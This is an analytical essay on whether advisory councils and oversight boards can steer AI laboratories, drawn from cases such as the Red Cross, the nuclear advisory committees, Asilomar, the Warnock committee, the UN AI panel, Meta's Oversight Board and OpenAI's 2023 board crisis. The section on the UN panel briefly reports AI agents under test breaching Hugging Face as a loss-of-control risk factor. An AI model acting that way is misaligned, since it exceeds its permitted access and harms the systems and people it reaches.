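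The veil helps with the medical model because nobody behind it knows whether they are ill, own shares in the laboratory or live in a country with good hospitals. In a world of eight billion people, each person would have a 1 in 160,000 chance of being a patient who dies waiting if release were delayed by a year, and a 1 in 80,000 chance of dying in the catastrophe if release were immediate. Someone who cares only about surviving would choose the delay. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, that person's risk from immediate release would fall to 1 in 800,000, and they would choose release.

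However, people behind the veil still have to decide how much risk to accept. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average outcome, as in this calculation. Rawls thought that, when choosing the basic rules of a society, they would guard against the worst outcome. A council that extended his caution to this case would probably delay at either probability. The council would also have to decide who is behind the veil. The catastrophe looks much worse if future generations are included. Gabriel's approach can therefore remove self-interest from the decision, but the council would have to make moral choices to set it up.

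The remaining answer is to let representatives of different outlooks bargain. Suppose one represents patients and wants a model released without delay, while another represents people who fear a catastrophe and wants a twelve-month delay. If they can bargain only over the delay, the rule for what happens without a deal determines the outcome. The patients' representative has no reason to accept any delay if the laboratory may release the model when talks fail, and the cautious representative has no reason to accept less than twelve months if the model stays locked until both agree.

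Bargaining works better when the representatives have more to trade. For example, they might consider releasing the model only to hospitals. If that saved 45,000 of the 50,000 patients and removed nine-tenths of the risk, the expected death toll would be 15,000 (5,000 patients and 10,000 people killed in a catastrophe), far lower than under either original proposal. A council that voted only on delay might never consider this option. But the side that does better without a deal would still want something in return, such as cheap access for poor countries or outside monitoring of the hospitals.

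Bargaining doesn't require anyone to pretend to be morally neutral, but it leaves out anyone without a representative, and future people can't send one. An even-handed voting rule doesn't satisfy a party that expects to lose every vote, which is one reason the Soviet Union opposed American plans for international control of atomic energy in 1946. A deal may also last only as long as the balance of power that produced it.

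### The Red Cross and the price of access

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the strongest example of a private body that enemies accept as neutral. Five citizens of Geneva founded it in 1863, and it is still a private association under Swiss law. Its governing assembly has 15 to 25 members, all Swiss, who choose their own successors, which seems an unpromising arrangement for a body that works in wars worldwide.

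The ICRC's neutrality works partly because governments gave it specific tasks. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which all UN member states have joined, its delegates may visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and speak to them without witnesses. In a civil war they have no automatic right of entry, but they may offer their services. The delegates inspect a prison, interview detainees in private, report to the authority in charge and return to check for changes.

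Delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) normally keep their findings confidential, because a commander who expects them to publicize what they see in his prison has a reason to keep them out. The rules of the International Criminal Court protect ICRC staff from being forced to testify about what they learned. The ICRC reserves the right to condemn violations publicly, but only if the violations are serious and repeated, if its staff witnessed them or they are well established, if private appeals have failed, and if publicity would help the victims.

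The ICRC avoids taking sides on who should win a war, but it does hold that torture is wrong. It judges prisons by rules that all the warring governments have signed, which is about as close as international politics comes to an overlapping consensus. An AI council would have no comparable treaty setting out how much risk a laboratory may take, so even a council as careful as the ICRC would have to take sides more often.

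Silence has also seriously harmed the ICRC. On 14 October 1942, its members discussed a public appeal on the conduct of the war that touched on the deportation of civilians. Many of them favoured it at first, but they dropped it after Philipp Etter, a committee member and that year's president of Switzerland, argued against it. Germany and its allies surrounded Switzerland at the time, so Etter had a political interest in the outcome. The ICRC has since called its response to the Holocaust a failure. In Iraq in 2003, its delegates saw American guards mistreating prisoners at Abu Ghraib and complained privately. The public learned of the abuse from leaked photographs in April 2004.

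Some of the doctors who founded Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, Doctors Without Borders) had concluded that such silence was wrong. Bernard Kouchner and other French doctors worked for the Red Cross during Nigeria's war against the breakaway state of Biafra, where a blockade was starving civilians. They had promised not to speak publicly about what they saw. Kouchner and several colleagues broke that promise and accused Nigeria of genocide. In 1971, they and a group of medical journalists founded MSF.

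Their example is more complicated than it sounds. The starvation was real, but the massacre many people feared did not follow Biafra's surrender in 1970, and Biafra's leaders had used foreign sympathy to help prolong the war. MSF's first charter told members not to comment on events, and the organisation gradually came to accept speaking out over the following years. In 1985 Ethiopia expelled MSF's French section for publicly condemning the forced resettlement of famine victims, so the section could no longer treat its patients there.

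An AI council would face the same choice. A laboratory might let members read unpublished test results if they promised secrecy. If the members then found the tests inadequate, they could protest privately and keep their access, or publish and probably lose it. A council meant to act as a conscience would be of little use if it never spoke publicly. The laboratory could also announce that the council had seen the results, and outsiders would not know whether the members were satisfied or were complaining without effect.

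The council could announce in advance when it would break its silence, as the ICRC does. Two separate bodies might be better, one with access and another free to speak publicly. In wars, the ICRC's silence is easier to defend because journalists and groups such as MSF can speak out.

### The Vatican and Anthropic

Anthropic has similarly given religious thinkers access in exchange for confidentiality, but without a treaty. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, a New York Times report in the Indian Express, describes months of private meetings with dozens of scholars. Many had to sign agreements not to reveal the company's unpublished research. Anthropic wanted their help in giving its model Claude a good character, and it wanted to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. The secrecy was not total, since the reporter interviewed 20 of the scholars.

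When Olah appeared beside the Pope at the encyclical's launch, critics saw Anthropic as borrowing the Church's reputation. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) reports that this has been called "pope washing". Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, called the unease a "valid concern". He credited Anthropic with taking ethics seriously, but worried that the appearance might endorse the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable so long as its makers can understand its thinking, when nobody yet knows how to control it. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican*, criticized the company for building potentially dangerous systems while calling for more oversight of them.

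The partisan website Independent Sentinel demanded "neutral parties, not partisans", chosen by elected officials. Its case rests partly on the claim, made without evidence, that Anthropic's founders want to make everyone follow the constitution they wrote for Claude.

Saunders makes a better case for involving elected officials by asking why the Pope is doing what Congress should be doing. In his view, a laboratory went to the Vatican for moral authority that no public institution could offer, because Congress is deadlocked and no federal AI agency exists. He also notes that the encyclical describes AI as "cultivated" rather than "built", which is close to Olah's vocabulary, though he admits nobody has evidence that Anthropic drafted any of it. Saunders also gives the obvious reply to his own question, which is that a church can publish moral teaching while legislatures write laws. That reply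 works as long as the Vatican only offers moral guidance.

The Vatican's defenders say it can't influence people it refuses to meet. A Vatican official quoted in National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* admitted that the invitation was unusual but said it showed Leo was serious about engaging the world. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, said in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* that Olah was probably the right choice from the industry. The theologian Charles Camosy told Religion News Service that Olah's presence would give the document credibility.

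Green and Camosy both attended Anthropic's meetings and know the company well, so they are informed but not disinterested. Green commented on Claude's constitution before its publication, as did Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's culture department. Camosy led a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the US Defense Department. Green also acknowledged that earlier ethics work with technology companies had not always made a difference.

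Better evidence of the Vatican's independence emerged in September. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical, objected to its position against AI consciousness and proposed pulling out of the launch, but then decided to attend and voice his disagreement. The commentator Hale (2026), in *NYT*, citing the same report, adds that Olah's team privately lobbied papal advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. Leo did not change his position, and the encyclical denies that AI systems feel joy or pain.

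The company tried to use its access, and the Pope did not give in. But he was defending a doctrine about human beings that the Church was already committed to. It is much less clear whether he would be as firm on a technical question, where he would depend on the laboratory for the facts.

The Vatican was not fully even-handed either. Meta, Google and Amazon had also sought its attention, but only Anthropic had a speaker at the launch. The Vatican has also never claimed to be morally neutral, since people consult it for its outlook. Leo warned that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few" (Fortune, 2026), and his warning would apply equally to a council of nine.

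### When elected officials choose

In 2001 US President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics to consider the morality of new technology. He chose its members, with the physician and philosopher Leon Kass as chair. His order allowed them to set out several views instead of seeking agreement. In July 2002 they unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split over cloning embryos for medical research. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium, and seven wanted to allow it under regulation.

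In February 2004 the White House dropped two of those seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, and appointed three new members. One of them, the political scientist Diana Schaub, had publicly condemned research that destroys embryos. Blackburn said the White House had removed her because she disagreed with its policy. She also said council reports had distorted the science, for example on the relative promise of embryonic and adult stem cells. More than 170 bioethicists signed a letter of protest.

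Kass replied in the Washington Post that the members' terms had already expired, that he had not known the new members' views on embryo research, and that his council was more diverse than any earlier American bioethics commission. The White House said it wanted people with other expertise. Kass could also point to the scientists Janet Rowley and Michael Gazzaniga, who had voted with Blackburn and kept their seats. But Rowley had joined Blackburn in criticising how the reports presented the science, so keeping her on the council doesn't show that they presented it fairly.

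Nobody outside the White House can be sure why it dropped Blackburn. An expired term explains why it could replace her, but not why it replaced her rather than one of the ten. Even on Kass's account, a president with a declared position on embryo research was free to choose who would advise him about it. Long, non-renewable terms would have given Blackburn some protection, though Bush would still have chosen the original members. A cross-party appointment rule would have reduced his control over the membership, but the members would still have had to decide what moral obligations people have to an embryo.

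In June 2009 the Obama administration dismissed the council a few months before its mandate ran out, saying it wanted a commission that would offer practical policy options instead of philosophical discussion.

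## What councils have achieved by advice alone

Congress never enacted the moratorium on cloning embryos for research that ten members of Bush's council had wanted. Other advisers have done better with no more formal power. Advice can change a decision without compelling it in four main ways:

- Information: the advisers tell the decider something she did not know or had weighed badly.
- Cost: if the advice is public, a decider who ignores it has to explain herself to voters, staff or allies.
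- Support: people who already wanted the same thing gain a text they can cite.
- Adoption: someone with authority writes the advice into a law or the conditions of a grant. It then binds people, though the advisers still command nobody.

Public pressure can stop a project only if the minister would lose more by defying the council than she would gain from the project. Suppose she would lose 4 by defying a respected council. The council could stop a project from which she would gain 3, but she would go ahead with one from which she would gain 10. To stop the second project, the advisers would have to persuade her that she would gain less than 4 from it, or find someone who can forbid it.

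### The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to stop the United States from dropping an atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had not asked for their opinion. They formed their committee after Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, briefed staff on the conclusions of the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb.

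In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued mostly from the national interest. They wrote that secrecy about the atomic bomb would protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists in other countries already understood the basic physics. Lasting safety required international control, and other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it. The group therefore proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If international control looked hopeless, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race while the American stockpile was small.

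Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Stimson may never have seen the report. Compton attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives an attack might save. He also belonged to the four-man Scientific Panel whose opinion the Interim Committee had actually requested. On 16 June the panel acknowledged in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that some scientists wanted a demonstration, but wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The two groups gave opposite political advice, though both disclaimed special competence in politics.

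Franck's committee could not use public pressure to get its advice followed, because the report was secret and the public did not know the bomb existed. The report also came after the Interim Committee had recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb without warning. The Chicago scientists were therefore asking it to reverse a recommendation that the Scientific Panel supported.

The report was more useful after the war, as evidence that scientists had foreseen the political problems before Hiroshima. Eugene Rabinowitch, its main drafter, had it declassified in early 1946 as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress adopted that August. The published version was incomplete. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the censors had removed purely political passages, including a fear that other nations would see the United States as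 "a nascent Germany" (the apparent wording).

The General Advisory Committee had much better access. Congress created it in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, and the president appointed its members. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the meeting on 29 and 30 October, which eight of the nine members attended.

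None of the eight advisers supported developing the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and warned that its explosive power would have no limit except the difficulty of delivering it. Six members wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

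The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, passed this advice to President Truman along with the commissioners' own views. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) records that three of the five commissioners opposed development for the time being. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Truman then consulted Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Acheson and Johnson favoured the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), and by their last meeting on 31 January 1950 Lilienthal had accepted that he could not stop it. That day Truman announced that work would continue (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). He approved all-out development in March.

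Truman had received the committee's advice, so lack of access does not explain why he rejected it. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but its reasons stayed secret, so Truman could reject them without answering them in public. Rejecting the bomb would have done him much more political harm than rejecting the advice, because members of Congress were pressing for an immediate programme, several prominent physicists supported them, and the Soviet test had frightened the public.

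Later writers disagree about whether Truman was right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York judged the committee's advice basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, American restraint would not have prevented a Soviet bomb, though the United States might still have been safe without its own for a few years.

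Oppenheimer also suffered for the advice. At his 1954 security hearing, government counsel questioned him about the annex he had signed against ever producing a super bomb. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reproduces an exchange in which he first described the committee's opposition as qualified, then conceded that the opposition in the annex was to the programme itself. The AEC revoked his clearance. The hearing covered much else, including his past associations with Communists, but a scientist asked for frank advice the following year would have had reason to be careful.

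Oppenheimer and Fermi supported using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the government used it. When they opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the government built it anyway. They were at least as eminent by then, so their standing cannot explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that in 1945 they agreed with what officials already intended to do.

### Rules that came with the money

The scientists who developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, warned of its risks themselves. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that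 October.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how work could resume. They recommended matching precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could proceed on an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt yet.

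The advisory committee met the day after the conference ended and began turning these recommendations into detailed rules. NIH issued them as guidelines in June 1976. The committee still could not give orders, but NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, which most American university biologists depended on. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost some of his federal funding and resigned as head of his division.

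The advice from Asilomar worked because it was adopted, and it helped that the funder had wanted it. The scientists had strong reasons of their own to comply. Many feared that Congress would impose stricter rules, and they could tolerate safety precautions if it meant getting back to work. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which probably made agreement possible.

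The grant conditions did not bind companies that took no federal money. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered private laboratories, but passed none, so NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme. Many joined, partly because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. The guidelines also could not bind other governments. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

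Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly closed the gap. In 1976 its city council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of local residents to study them. The residents heard scientists on both sides for several months and recommended the NIH guidelines with a few additional safeguards. In February 1977 the council made these rules law for private laboratories as well as universities. The city used the text that NIH's advisers had supplied, although they had no authority over it.

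NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experiments did not produce the feared accidents. The researchers who benefited had a large say in the rules, which could suggest capture. But the evidence of safety was real, and after 1978 the committee included more people from outside laboratory science, such as lawyers and ethicists. It then began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy in public meetings.

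The committee's role shrank as the Food and Drug Administration took over regulation. The FDA could legally block a trial, whoever paid for it, and in 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve gene therapy trials. From 2014 the committee reviewed only exceptional cases. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews because it judged that they duplicated other oversight, and replaced the committee with one that advises on emerging biotechnologies more generally. The committee was meant to be temporary but lasted 45 years. When it ended, the public lost a place to hear experts argue about individual trials.

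### Fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a laboratory, but no British law specifically governed how those embryos could be used. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock, to give moral advice. Its 16 members included doctors, a barrister, a professor of theology and the biologist Anne McLaren. Of the bodies discussed here, this committee is the closest to a council of moral figures, although its members were much less famous than a typical Nobel laureate.

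In 1984, Warnock's committee recommended a licensing authority for IVF and embryo research, and a criminal ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a faint line that marks where the body will form, appears around day 14. Before then the embryo can still split into twins, so some people doubt that it is yet a single individual.

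The committee's members disagreed about when a human life begins to matter, so they asked how people ought to treat an embryo, a question the law had to answer anyway. They did not claim that the 14-day limit settled the embryo's moral status. Warnock also defended the limit on practical grounds. Development is gradual and any line is partly arbitrary, but a fixed number of days is easy for everyone to understand, and an inspector can enforce it.

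Seven of the committee's 16 members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed all such research, and four others opposed creating embryos for it. The committee printed their objections in the report, so opponents of research could see that someone on the committee had argued their case, and members of parliament could see exactly where the committee disagreed.

Parliament was slow to accept the Warnock committee's advice. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's private member's bill to ban embryo research, and opponents stopped it only by using parliamentary procedure. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied the Warnock rules. This gave scientists several years to show that they could keep within a limit. Scientists and patients' groups also campaigned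 hard, arguing that research could help families avoid inherited diseases.

The government eventually offered parliament a choice between a ban and licensed research. In April 1990 the Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. The Act included the 14-day limit and created a licensing authority with legal powers.

An American case helps show which parts of this mattered. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department, also proposed a 14-day limit after being asked about IVF. The department never acted on the report and let the board lapse in 1980. Because federal rules required the board's approval before the government could fund IVF research, the government funded none for more than a decade. Both bodies had an official request and proposed the same limit, but the British one also had ministers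 willing to bring a bill, organised supporters who kept citing its report, and a parliament that voted.

Scientists also gave up little by accepting the 14-day limit, because in the 1980s nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for nearly that long. Researchers came close to the limit only in 2016, and some have since asked for a longer one. By contrast, a council that asked a frontier laboratory to postpone a profitable system would be asking for an immediate sacrifice.

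### The UN's scientific panel

The newest of these bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a much narrower job. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires it to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs. The panel can therefore report to governments that tests for dangerous behaviour are unreliable, but it can't tell a laboratory to wait for better ones.

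The resolution set out how to choose the 40 members. Secretary-General Guterres held an open call with published criteria, and candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people were considered. Three UN bodies, which work on telecommunications, digital technology, and education and science, reviewed them. Guterres then recommended the 40 for the General Assembly to appoint for three years.

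The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States requested a vote on the appointment of members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The American representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and told the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies of strategic importance. The Inquirer also reported an American complaint that the selection had not been transparent.

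The complaint about regulation is weak, because the panel has no power to regulate and is not allowed even to make prescriptions. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the published criteria explain who was eligible but not why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said helped run a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one member without opposing or abstaining on the other 39.

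The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that nobody could guarantee control of the most advanced systems, and that the United States held 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Maria Ressa, a co-chair, said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included. Requiring consensus makes the findings harder to dismiss but tends to exclude early warnings, which are usually disputed. The panel acknowledged that by the time policymakers have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

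The panel's first brief, on 21 September, came out much faster. It dealt with a breach of the company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing that summer. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence of safety. It came about as close to a recommendation as its mandate allows when it suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

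Governments have so far responded to the July report mostly with discussion. They received it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led one of its sessions, wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that the panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. But the Dialogue's main product is a summary by its co-chairs, who are not due to seek "common understandings" between governments until the second Dialogue in 2027. By early October 2026, no government had visibly changed a law because of the report or the summary. That is only a weak criticism so far, since Warnock's advice took six years to become law.

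Philip Lee, who heads the World Association for Christian Communication, noted on the World Council of Churches' blog that the panel's July report calls transparency and accountability "key pillars" of access to justice but identifies no mechanism to provide them. The panel said this was because nobody has yet turned oversight of AI agents into a measurable requirement, but Lee called that an excuse.

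He is partly right. The panel may not prescribe policy, but it can still compare existing mechanisms, such as liability, licensing and compulsory incident reports, and describe how well each works. Its September brief discussed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But if the panel recommended one of these for AI companies, it would exceed its mandate and give the United States a better argument than it had in February. This matters because the Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate at its 2027–28 session.

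Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel can stay out of politics. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions, and that the panel warns about concentrated power while encouraging a spread of AI that would depend on the same few companies. His criticism suggests that the "non-prescriptive" rule hides some moral judgements without removing them. Warnock's committee made its judgements openly, and readers could see who disagreed.

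### What separates the successes from the failures

Advice changed conduct when somebody with power acted on it. NIH did so through its grants, Cambridge through an ordinance and the British parliament through a statute. An official request helped but was not enough, because the US government asked for advice on both the hydrogen bomb and IVF and did not act on it. Eminence was not enough either. Franck had a Nobel Prize but could not get past Stimson's aide. A group such as The Elders would have a large advantage over Franck because it can publish its advice, but it would still need a government or funder to act on it.

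The content of the advice probably mattered just as much. The recombinant DNA rules let biologists go back to work, and the 14-day limit barely restricted their research at the time. The two nuclear committees asked a government to hold back a weapon during a war or an arms race. A request to slow down frontier AI is more like the committees' requests, because laboratories and governments both fear that a rival will carry on.

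These few famous cases can't show how often advice works. Historians write about committees that won or lost dramatically, while hundreds of reports go unstudied, so the usual success rate could be much lower than it looks here. It could also be higher, if officials quietly drop bad ideas because they expect an advisory body to object. A fairer test would take every committee a government appointed over some period, list their recommendations in advance, and count how many became policy.

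Even that count would not show that the committees caused the policies. Governments often ask for advice when they already intend to act, and sensible advisers recommend what might be accepted. Britain might have adopted something like the 14-day limit without Warnock, since the American board had already proposed it. It is less likely that parliament would have settled on any limit as easily without a report that both sides had spent six years arguing about.

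## Oversight boards inside technology companies

Parliament took six years to act on the Warnock committee's advice. A company can give outsiders power over its decisions much faster, by signing a contract or amending its charter, but it can sometimes revoke that power just as quickly. How binding the arrangement is depends on who else must agree before the company can change it.

Lawyers have four main devices for this. The simplest is a contract. A laboratory can sign an agreement to delay any release that a council objects to, and the council can sue if the laboratory breaks it. A court might only award compensation, though, and a council that has lost no money would get little. People outside the agreement usually can't sue, and the two parties can agree to cancel it at any time.

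A company can also fund its overseers through a trust, whose trustees must spend the money for a stated purpose. If the trust is irrevocable, the company cannot take the money back during a dispute with the overseers, but it can still refuse to add more when the money runs out.

A special class of shares gives its holder specific voting rights, such as electing some of the directors, often with no claim on profits. These rights last until someone amends the company's charter, and the charter can specify whose consent that requires. If other shareholders can abolish the special share by simple majority, it protects very little.

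The last device gives a non-profit the right to appoint the company's board. Investors can't buy the non-profit, because it has no shares. But its directors can agree to loosen their control over the company, and usually only a state attorney general, who supervises charities, can stop them.

### Boards that could only advise

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. Neither company ever published the names of the board's members. Later press accounts describe a meeting of the board in August 2015 at SpaceX, attended by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. Four months later Musk helped to launch OpenAI, a direct rival. Outsiders could not object to his conflict of interest at the time because they did not know he was involved.

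Even if the promise was an enforceable contract, the people best placed to enforce it were the founders, who now worked for Google. They spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

DeepMind's health division was more open. In 2016 it appointed nine outsiders to review its work with British hospitals and let them publish what they found. They produced two annual reports, both containing criticisms. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division. The panel ended without Google having to dismiss the reviewers, because the reorganisation removed the division they were reviewing.

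Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Unlike Google's 2019 council, it lasted long enough to advise the company. In 2019 it recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 Axon asked about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted against it by eight to four. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools.

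Nine of the 12 members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The resignations and public outcry seem to have persuaded Axon after the board's vote had not. But members can only resign once, and Axon was free to set up a new advisory group with different people. Axon also did not follow the 2019 advice indefinitely. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list, and Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, publicly questioned the decision.

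### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further by both setting up a trust and promising to obey its Oversight Board's rulings. The board has taken cases since October 2020. Users can appeal Meta's decisions to remove a post or leave one up, and Meta can also refer cases. The first 20 members included a former prime minister of Denmark and Tawakkol Karman, a Nobel peace laureate, so the board resembles a council of moral figures more than most company bodies do.

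Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the Oversight Board's members and staff. Meta chose the first four co-chairs and then selected the other members with them. Since then the board has mostly found its own new members, and the trustees formally appoint them.

The board can hear only a small fraction of the appeals it receives, and it tries to choose cases that raise a wider problem. In 2022, users sent nearly 1.3 million appeals and the board published 12 case decisions. In 2023, it decided 53 cases out of about 400,000 appeals, or roughly one in 7,500.

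Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a decision about a particular post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the board's policy advice, but may reject it. In June 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and urged it to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

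Meta has generally obeyed the board's rulings on individual posts. By the board's own count in 2025, about three-quarters of its more than 300 policy recommendations were in place, in progress or already Meta's practice. That count is generous because it includes things Meta says it was already doing and gives a minor change to a notification the same weight as a change to the rules on hate speech.

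Meta did not consult its Oversight Board on its largest policy decision of recent years, in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily, but Meta kept the changes. The board still hears cases, and in January 2026 it took its first about whether Meta was right to disable an account permanently. Its funding will eventually run out unless Meta adds more.

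Meta could give the board binding power over individual posts because hardly any single post matters to its business. A frontier laboratory could similarly let outsiders overrule its model's answers to particular questions with little effect on its business. Letting them decide whether to release the model would affect the business far more, and Meta never gave its board comparable power.

### Five days at OpenAI

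OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company under the non-profit's control to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. The non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, and on paper they could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. In November 2023 the board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

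- On Friday 17 November, four directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.
- Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. Talks failed on Sunday, and the directors appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.
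- On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed the letter, and so did Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman.
- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

OpenAI's directors never lost their legal power, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them, but the company would not carry on without Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his reinstatement to a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was probably decisive, because it let them leave without giving up their work.

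The directors could have held firm and let the staff leave. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But the staff would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which had no board with a duty to humanity, so holding firm might have ended the oversight and left the AI project largely intact.

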